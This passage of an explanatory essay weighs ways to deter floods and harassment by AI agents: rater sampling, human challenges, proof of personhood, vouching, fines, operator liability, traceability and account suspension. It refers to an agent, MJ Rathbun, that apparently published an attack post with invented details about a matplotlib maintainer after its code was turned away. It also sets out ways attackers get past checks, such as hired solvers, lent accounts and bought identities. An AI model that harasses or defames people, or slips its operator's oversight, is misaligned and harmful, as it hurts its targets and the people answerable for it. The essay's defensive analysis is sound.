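The researchers prefer to rely on a sample of raters. If the system drew 1% of eligible accounts at random to judge each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost to about $3,000. Genuine volunteers would pay nothing extra. X, which employs several of the researchers, has introduced a version of this that checks each note's score against ratings it requested from volunteers. Sampling works here because the attacker needs many accounts to agree, so it can't be applied to ordinary posts, which need only one account.

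### Challenges that people have to repeat

The remaining proposals try to increase what an attacker must spend on each account. One is to check repeatedly that a person is present. *Human Challenge Oracle* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, 2026) proposes short tasks such as matching a distorted picture, following a moving object or reading a random phrase aloud. To stay active, an account must complete a new task in every period, perhaps daily, and it has only a few seconds to respond. Each answer counts for one account, so the work rises in proportion to the number of accounts. If a person can do 20 tasks in a period, for example, five people can keep at most 100 accounts active.

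In a small trial, 30 people did 80 tasks each. They succeeded 85 to 100% of the time, depending on the type of task, and took 6 to 15 seconds on average. AI models succeeded at most 18% of the time and completed almost none of the tasks that involved speech, movement or sustained attention. However, the models are unnamed and the trial is nearly a year old. AI agents have become much better at using websites since then, and in the tests cited in *Clear Human Web*, challenges on websites did little to stop them. Maleki and colleagues accept that their scheme works only while people have an advantage over AI, and that sites would have to keep replacing the tasks.

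The tasks would add little to the cost of an attack even if AI never learned to do them. The flood in the earlier table takes 334 accounts for three days. At one 10-second task per account per day, the attacker needs less than three hours of work, which costs about $70 at $25 an hour and less than $6 at $2 an hour. An honest member who visits every day spends an hour a year on the same tasks.

The tasks are fairly good for privacy and anonymity, since a site can check the response without storing it or learning anyone's name. They are worse for access, because people with impaired sight, hearing or movement may be unable to do some of them, and a person who fails 15% of the time will often have to try again.

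A real person can also do the task for an agent in seconds, without letting it use their name. The task might still stop an unattended agent until its operator came back. But MJ Rathbun's operator was already sending it short replies, and could have completed a daily task without reading anything the agent had written.

### Waiting under one's own name

Making people wait can impose a much larger burden per submission. In Naito's scheme, each person may make a few ordinary submissions freely. To make more, or to submit something unusually long, they must wait at an office that checks their identity documents at the start and end of the wait. They then receive a code that admits one submission. If the basic wait is two hours, a submission eight times the length threshold would require 16 hours, which the person could split into several visits.

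Leaving aside smaller costs, someone will go through with this only if

v > w·h

where v is what the submission is worth to them, w is the value of an hour of their time and h is the number of hours. At $25 an hour, a wait of just over four hours would stop an attack worth $100. That is within reach of an institution, whereas very few people would pay a $100 fee to post something. But the free allowance would let the attack through, because a single false complaint is well within what an honest person might send. To stop it, a licensing board would have to make everyone wait, including a patient with a true complaint about a doctor.

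Attackers can hire people to wait for them, but each submission still requires the full wait, so the total cost grows with the number of submissions. If the waiting is online, the helper can live anywhere, and a four-hour wait at $2 an hour costs only $8. Naito recognises that high-value submissions would get through, and calculates that deterring one worth 10,000 to a person whose time costs 30 an hour would take a wait of more than 330 hours.

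This is one of the harshest proposals for honest people. They could no longer remain anonymous to the office, and it is hardest on people who are disabled, live far away or can't take time off work. Naito does not recommend it as it stands, but offers it as evidence that an institution can limit its workload without judging the content of submissions. Naito would start with limits per verified person and a cap on reviewers' hours, which protects the staff but lengthens the queue when too many complaints arrive.

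An agent can't show a passport or sit in an office, so requiring someone to appear in person with a passport would stop an unattended agent until somebody agreed to go. However, that person wouldn't have to read the complaint, and a hired helper would have little reason to.

### One account per person

Proof of personhood tries to give each person exactly one account, which a phone number does not do. Some systems enrol people by a physical feature, as Worldcoin does by scanning their irises. Others rely on people who know each other to confirm that a newcomer is real, or on events that everyone attends at the same time, since nobody can be in two places at once.

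If this works, a banned harasser can't return by buying another account for 30 cents, and needs another person's identity. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Web fraud enters a new age as complete 'synthetic identities' can now* that criminals sell complete false identities for $200 and up, and that these can pass the checks banks make on new customers. If a site's checks were about as strict as a bank's, the 334 accounts for the flood would cost nearly $67,000, compared with $100 at 30 cents each. The identities would probably be cheaper in bulk, and one might work on many sites.

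The harasser still has one genuine identity, which is enough for a single post. At 30 posts per account, the campaign of 50 messages would need two accounts, so the harasser would have to borrow or buy a second identity or post more slowly. Proof of personhood also shows only that a person once enrolled. Maleki and colleagues point out that keeping the account running afterwards costs nothing extra and that software can do it.

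Lending an account is therefore easy. An operator can enrol, log in and leave the account to an agent, and the site will still treat it as a verified human's. Other people might rent out their identities, particularly where the rent is worth several days' wages. The lender risks losing the only account they can ever have on that site, but that would matter mainly to people who use it.

How much privacy people lose depends on the design. A system built on iris scans or passports creates records that people can't change if somebody steals them. Cryptography can let each site learn only that an account belongs to a unique person, so members could keep using pseudonyms. But they have to trust whoever enrolls them, and a whistleblower may not. People without documents, or without a scanner nearby, can't take part.

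### Vouching for newcomers

Open-source projects have turned to vouching, which requires neither money nor official documents. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool for projects that were receiving too much worthless machine-written code. Willison (2026) explains in *Vouch* that only people whom existing contributors vouch for can contribute, and that contributors can "denounce" someone who behaves very badly to block them. Each project decides whom to vouch for and on what grounds.

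GitHub has taken a milder approach by offering projects optional limits on contributions. The company explained in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026), published the day after MJ Rathbun's attack, that it left the choice to each project because restrictions can fall hardest on well-meaning first-time contributors. Some projects had already gone further and accepted contributions by invitation only.

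Nobody at matplotlib knew MJ Rathbun's account, so a vouching requirement would probably have kept the agent's code out and perhaps prevented the quarrel. But like a fee, it would not have stopped the post on the agent's own website. It would also have shut out beginners, whom nobody can vouch for yet, whereas matplotlib's human-in-the-loop policy let strangers contribute.

To get past this barrier, an attacker has to earn somebody's trust, but doing so once can be enough for many accounts. If one careless member may vouch for 100 newcomers, an attacker has to deceive only that member to get 100 accounts approved. A project can limit how many people each member may vouch for, or take away a member's standing when someone they vouched for turns out to be abusive. The second rule would make members more careful, but also less willing to help a stranger.

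Projects can pool their lists so that a contributor trusted by one is known to the others, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. This spares established contributors from starting again at every project. Pooling denunciations is riskier. Suppose each of 20 projects has a 1% chance of wrongly denouncing a contributor. If every project blocks anyone another has denounced, the contributor has an 18% chance of losing access to all 20. A harasser could do the same damage by persuading one project to denounce the target, and an accusation written by an agent might be enough.

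Contributors can stay pseudonymous, because others need to know their work, not their legal names. They give up some privacy, though, since a public list shows which projects trust them and which have denounced them. The list mostly excludes people without contacts, such as students and programmers far from where maintainers meet.

A trusted contributor can still let an agent use their account, and the other maintainers would see a name they know. Unlike the buyer of a 30-cent account, that contributor would risk a reputation built over months or years. An operator who leaves an agent unattended may not think about that risk until the agent has attacked someone.

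## Making the person behind the agent pay

Fees, deposits, rate limits and vouching can't stop an attacker from posting on their own website, but a court can penalise the person responsible wherever the post appears. Unless a court makes a mistake, it also penalises only abusers. A site would have to charge everyone $100 to stop a post worth $100 to its author. If courts fined abusers $1,000 and wrongly fined the author of one harmless post in 100,000, a harmless post would cost its author an average of one cent. However, courts can only fine abusers who are caught, and catching them is difficult.

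### Why a large fine can be a weak threat

In the break-even formula, a penalty adds p·F to the cost of an attack, where p is the chance of the penalty and F is its size. For a fine or an award of damages, p is the chance that the attacker is identified, loses the case and pays. Suppose targets identify one attacker in 20, win half of those cases and collect from one loser in 10. An attacker then has a 1 in 400 chance of paying, so an award of $10,000 adds only $25 to the average cost of an attack.

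| Penalty | Chance of paying it | Average cost per attack | Attack worth $20 | Attack worth $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 100,000 | $10 | Still worthwhile | Still worthwhile |
| $10,000 | 1 in 400 | $25 | Not worthwhile | Still worthwhile |
| $10,000 | 1 in 50 | $200 | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| $150 | Certain | $150 | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

Even these figures exaggerate the effect of the largest fine. Someone who has only $5,000 can't pay $1 million, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing everything costs them an average of 5 cents. People may also ignore a remote risk. In his 2013 review of the research, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment.

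Flooding a target with messages is riskier for the attacker than posting once, because every message is another chance to make a mistake. If each message had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing who sent it, someone who sent 1,000 would have a 63% chance of being identified.

### The CAN-SPAM Act

The United States tried to penalise spammers with the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003. The Act bans false sender information and misleading subject lines, and requires commercial emails to include a postal address and a way to unsubscribe. But it doesn't require the recipient's consent, so a company can legally send someone unwanted advertising until they object. Congress also overrode most stricter state laws, including a California law that would have required consent and let recipients sue. Under the federal Act, only government agencies, state attorneys general and internet access providers can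 sue.

Spammers who hid their identities could ignore these rules at little risk, and those who lost in court often couldn't pay. In 2008 Facebook won $873 million under the Act from Adam Guerbuez, a Canadian who had spammed its users. Facebook did not expect to collect most of it, and Guerbuez later declared bankruptcy. Seven years after the Act took effect, spam still made up about three quarters of email. Filters and pressure on merchants' banks hurt spammers more than the Act did.

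A stricter version would still have missed most harassment, because the Act covers only commercial email.

### Robocall fines

Robocalls, which play a recorded or artificial voice, are a closer precedent because American regulators can fine some callers who aren't selling anything. Harton (2019) reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, had imposed $208 million in fines over four years but collected $6,790. The FCC can't sue for unpaid fines, so it has to refer them to the Justice Department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), the department actively pursued two of the nine cases it received between January 2018 and November 2023.

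Other enforcement has recovered more. In Compliance's *Report Says Most Robocall-Related Fines Are Not Being Paid* puts collections at about $121 million of the $1.5 billion in penalties since 2004, or 8%. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which runs the national Do Not Call list, probably obtained most of those penalties, although the article attributes them to the FCC. Collections from people who violated the list's rules have since reached nearly $400 million, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

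A 2024 case shows how little a large fine may achieve against an individual. The political consultant Steve Kramer paid $150 for an AI imitation of President Biden's voice and used it in robocalls urging people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The FCC fined him $6 million and referred the unpaid fine to the Justice Department two months later. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) states that neither agency collected any robocall penalties in 2024. The Congressional Research Service says the Justice Department "recovered" $9.9 million from an Idaho resident that year, but this may mean only that a court ordered the payment.

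Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried Kramer's calls, agreed to pay $1 million and check its customers more carefully. A company that wants to stay in business is easier to penalise than an individual who may have no money. A bill in Congress would require phone companies to post a bond before they can operate.

### What caller authentication achieved

The FCC has also tried to raise the chance of catching illegal callers. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company attaches a digital signature and one of three ratings to each call. The top rating means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. The middle rating means it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed that right, and the lowest means it has verified neither. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the rating to decide whether to connect the call,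 label it as likely spam or block it.

Large phone companies had to adopt the system by June 2021, but many calls still arrive without a signature. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) puts the share of signed calls at 54.8%, the highest recorded by TransNexus, which sells authentication software. TNS (2026), another vendor, reports that 85% of calls between the largest carriers were signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% of calls between smaller ones.

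The ratings are informative but easy to misuse. In TransNexus's data, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with the top rating and 7.8% of those with the lowest. But the ten companies with the highest proportion of robocalls gave the top rating to 71% of the calls they signed. Lingo had given the top rating to Kramer's calls, even though they displayed someone else's number.

Authentication has not ended robocalls. Americans received between 50 and 55 billion a year for five years, including 52.5 billion in 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. The total fell to 48.7 billion in the 12 months to July 2026, but ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) reports that monthly calls had risen more than 15% since October. These counts include wanted calls, such as appointment reminders, but telemarketing and suspected scams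 made up 49% of the July total.

The Congressional Research Service reports that the system gets credit for an 11% fall in illegal and high-volume robocalls between 2021 and 2022, but says its effect on the total number of robocalls is hard to determine. Some callers may have switched to text messages, which the system doesn't cover. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023.

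Cutting off phone companies may have had a quicker effect. In August 2025 the FCC removed nearly 1,400 of them from a database, which meant that other companies could no longer accept their calls. Robocalls reached their lowest level in several years that October, before rising again. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that the removals caused the drop. In November 2026 the FCC also voted to bar several Chinese companies from direct access to American phone numbers, as described by Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*

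### Whether the operator is liable

No court appears to have ruled on harassment by an AI agent. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) writes that the law on liability is unclear even when an agent breaks into a company's computers without being told to.

The operator is the most obvious person to sue. A US appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, reasoned similarly in an August 2026 case about hacking law. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for its user. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court found Perplexity unlikely to be liable because the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers and the agent was "a tool, not a person". The case did not concern harassment, and the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws.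 If courts applied the same reasoning to harassment, it would point to the operator as the person responsible.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. But a target of defamation or harassment still has to prove the rest of the case, which usually includes some fault or intent on the defendant's part.

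In American defamation law, the target must show that someone made a false and damaging statement about them to at least one other person. A private individual usually also has to show that the defendant was at least careless about whether it was true. A public figure has to show that the defendant knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. An operator who tells an agent to spread a lie would meet either standard. If the operator never read the agent's post, the target would have to argue that it was careless to let an agent publish claims about real people without checking them.

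That argument would probably have been stronger in the matplotlib case once the operator knew about the angry reaction and left the agent running. Some of the post would still have been hard to sue over, because courts often treat words like "insecure" as opinion, so the invented details would matter more to a lawsuit.

Harassment laws are a worse fit for an unattended agent. The US federal cyberstalking law requires an intent to harm, harass or intimidate, and at least two acts. England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 also requires repeated conduct, but it covers people who ought to have known their conduct was harassment. The Act might cover an operator who ignores complaints while an agent keeps sending messages, but not one whose agent publishes a single post.

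Liability for carelessness could still make operators take precautions. Suppose an unwatched agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking someone in a given month, and reading everything it posts that month would take $25 of the operator's time. Reading the posts saves the operator money only if an attack would cost them more than $25,000 on average. A setting that makes the agent ask before naming a real person might cost only $1 a month in interruptions, so it would be worthwhile if an attack cost the operator more than $1,000.

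### Model providers, software authors and hosts

Model providers have more money than most operators, but proving that anyone at the company was at fault is harder. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google after its chatbots invented accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record. In July 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the case. As a public figure, Starbuck must eventually prove that the people at Google responsible for the statements knew they were false or recklessly ignored that possibility (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). He had written to Google's legal department before the 22 statements at issue appeared, which may help him prove that those people knew. In the ruling, the judge assumed for the time being that Starbuck's allegations were true and did not find Google liable.

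An earlier plaintiff, Mark Walters, lost a similar case against OpenAI in Georgia in 2025. OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had no evidence that anyone there could have known that the answer he sued over would probably be false. Complaining to the provider may therefore help the next target as well as the first, because the company can no longer say it didn't know.

In May 2026 a Munich court treated an AI's words as Google's own, which avoided the question of what anyone at Google intended. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it shows above search results, had falsely linked two publishers to subscription scams, and the court ordered Google to stop repeating most of the contested claims. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's reasons: the summaries used their own words and structure, they contained claims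 found in none of the sources, and the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to hold responsible for those claims.

Google faces up to €250,000 for each violation of the order, so the penalty applies only when it repeats a claim. The decision is preliminary, and Google plans to appeal (Moody, 2026, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*).

The Munich case did not concern harassment by an agent either. Google showed the text to readers on its own page, whereas a company that supplies a model to an agent's operator doesn't publish the result. Vetrugno (2026) argues in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the principle covers any company that places a generative system between itself and the public. That would apply more easily to a shop's customer-service agent than to a hobbyist's agent. The security writer Bruce Schneier, whom Moody quotes, expects such liability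 to make many uses of agents unprofitable and is content with that.

Developers of free agent software don't run the agent or know whom it is writing about, so a target suing them would probably have to show that the software itself was unreasonably dangerous.

In the United States, a federal law called Section 230 protects website hosts from most liability for other people's posts. Some courts may make an exception when the host's own AI helped create the material. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes an early ruling, Bouck, that lets such a claim proceed, but other courts don't have to follow it. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The act doesn't cover false accusations.

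A new legal form could make it harder to hold the person behind an agent liable. In July 2026, Delaware officials proposed giving corporate personhood to companies run by AI (Claims Journal, 2026). If only the company were liable for what its agent wrote, a target could win the case but the company might have no money to pay.

### Tracing an agent to its operator

Before a court can penalise an operator, somebody has to find them. Giving each agent an identifier could make this easier. The operator would register with a trusted organisation, and the agent would attach its identifier to every post. The public would see only the identifier, and the organisation would reveal the operator's name if a court ordered it to. If this raised the chance of paying a $10,000 award from 1 in 400 to 1 in 50, the expected penalty would rise from $25 to $200, which would deter someone who values the attack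 at $100.

Agents don't always disclose that they are agents. Before the lawsuit, Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block its agent, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Even that label would have identified only the software, not the person using it.

Identifiers may work best for unattended agents, since an operator who doesn't expect trouble has less reason to avoid registering. But MJ Rathbun's operator chose to be anonymous from the start. Experience with phone calls also suggests that identifiers would achieve little if many sites accepted agents without them, or if issuers didn't check who was registering. In *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), the FCC concedes that its measures are "only as effective as the voice service providers that implement them".

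Model providers' records could also help, because a provider may be able to match an attack to the account it came from and the card used to pay for it. However, HaystackID, writing about the Perplexity case, notes that evidence of what an agent did may be split between the user's device, the user's account and the provider's systems. MJ Rathbun's operator split the evidence further by using several providers.

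Getting those records can cost more than the case is worth to the target. If a lawyer charged $5,000 to obtain them, the target in the earlier example, who lost $750 on average, would have little reason to pay. Phone companies have made tracing cheaper by cooperating through an industry group. Each company in the chain must say within 24 hours who sent it a suspicious call, so investigators no longer need a separate subpoena for each company.

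Even so, the group began only 3,606 traces of suspected illegal robocalls in 2024, about one for every 15 million robocalls of all kinds. One trace can expose a campaign of many calls, so that ratio understates the coverage. Of the traces completed that year, 69% ended with the phone company warning or cutting off the caller, down from 84% the year before.

### Suspending accounts

A model provider, payment company or web host can suspend an account without knowing its owner's real name or waiting for a court. Suppose an operator needs two hours, worth $50, to set up the agent again elsewhere, and providers suspend half of the accounts that attack someone. The average cost to an attacker is then $25, the same as if one attacker in 400 had to pay a $10,000 court award. That would deter someone who values the attack at $20 but not someone who values it at $100.

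Suspension is more useful against an unattended agent, because it can work even if the operator isn't paying attention. A model provider can stop the agent from writing, and a host can take down the page, which also limits the harm from an attack that has already happened. A payment company has less influence over a grudge-holder, whose only payments may be a few small bills.

Quick decisions also produce mistakes, and a target could lose their own account because of an attacker's false reports. A provider could reduce this risk by pausing the agent's posting while still letting the owner log in, see the complaint and appeal.

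Operators who use open-weight models are harder to penalize. An operator can download the trained model and run it on their own computer, so no provider has a record of what the agent wrote or an account to suspend. The developer can't recall downloaded copies. Websites and hosts still have their own records and can remove the agent's posts, but they may not know who is behind an account. Stricter rules for model providers would therefore mostly affect operators who still use their services, including many who mean no harm.

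### What traceability costs anonymous speakers

Any system that makes attackers easier to identify also makes people with good reasons to hide easier to identify. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a domestic violence shelter that conceals its phone number. A nurse reporting a dangerous hospital might use an AI agent to organise the evidence and send it to a journalist. If the agent's provider kept a record of this, the hospital could try to obtain it through a lawsuit, and the nurse might decide not to take the risk.

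A leak of the names the organisation holds could expose many innocent people. If one registered operator in 10,000 used an agent to attack someone, the leak would expose 9,999 others for every attacker.

Courts can limit this harm by examining a claim before they order anyone to reveal a name. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court protected an anonymous critic of a town councilman. It required people who sue over anonymous posts to give evidence for the parts of their claim that don't depend on the author's identity before they can learn the name. But this requirement also makes a genuine target's case slower and more expensive, which lowers the chance that an attacker ever pays. Whistleblowers may also still fear that the organisation holding the names will leak them.
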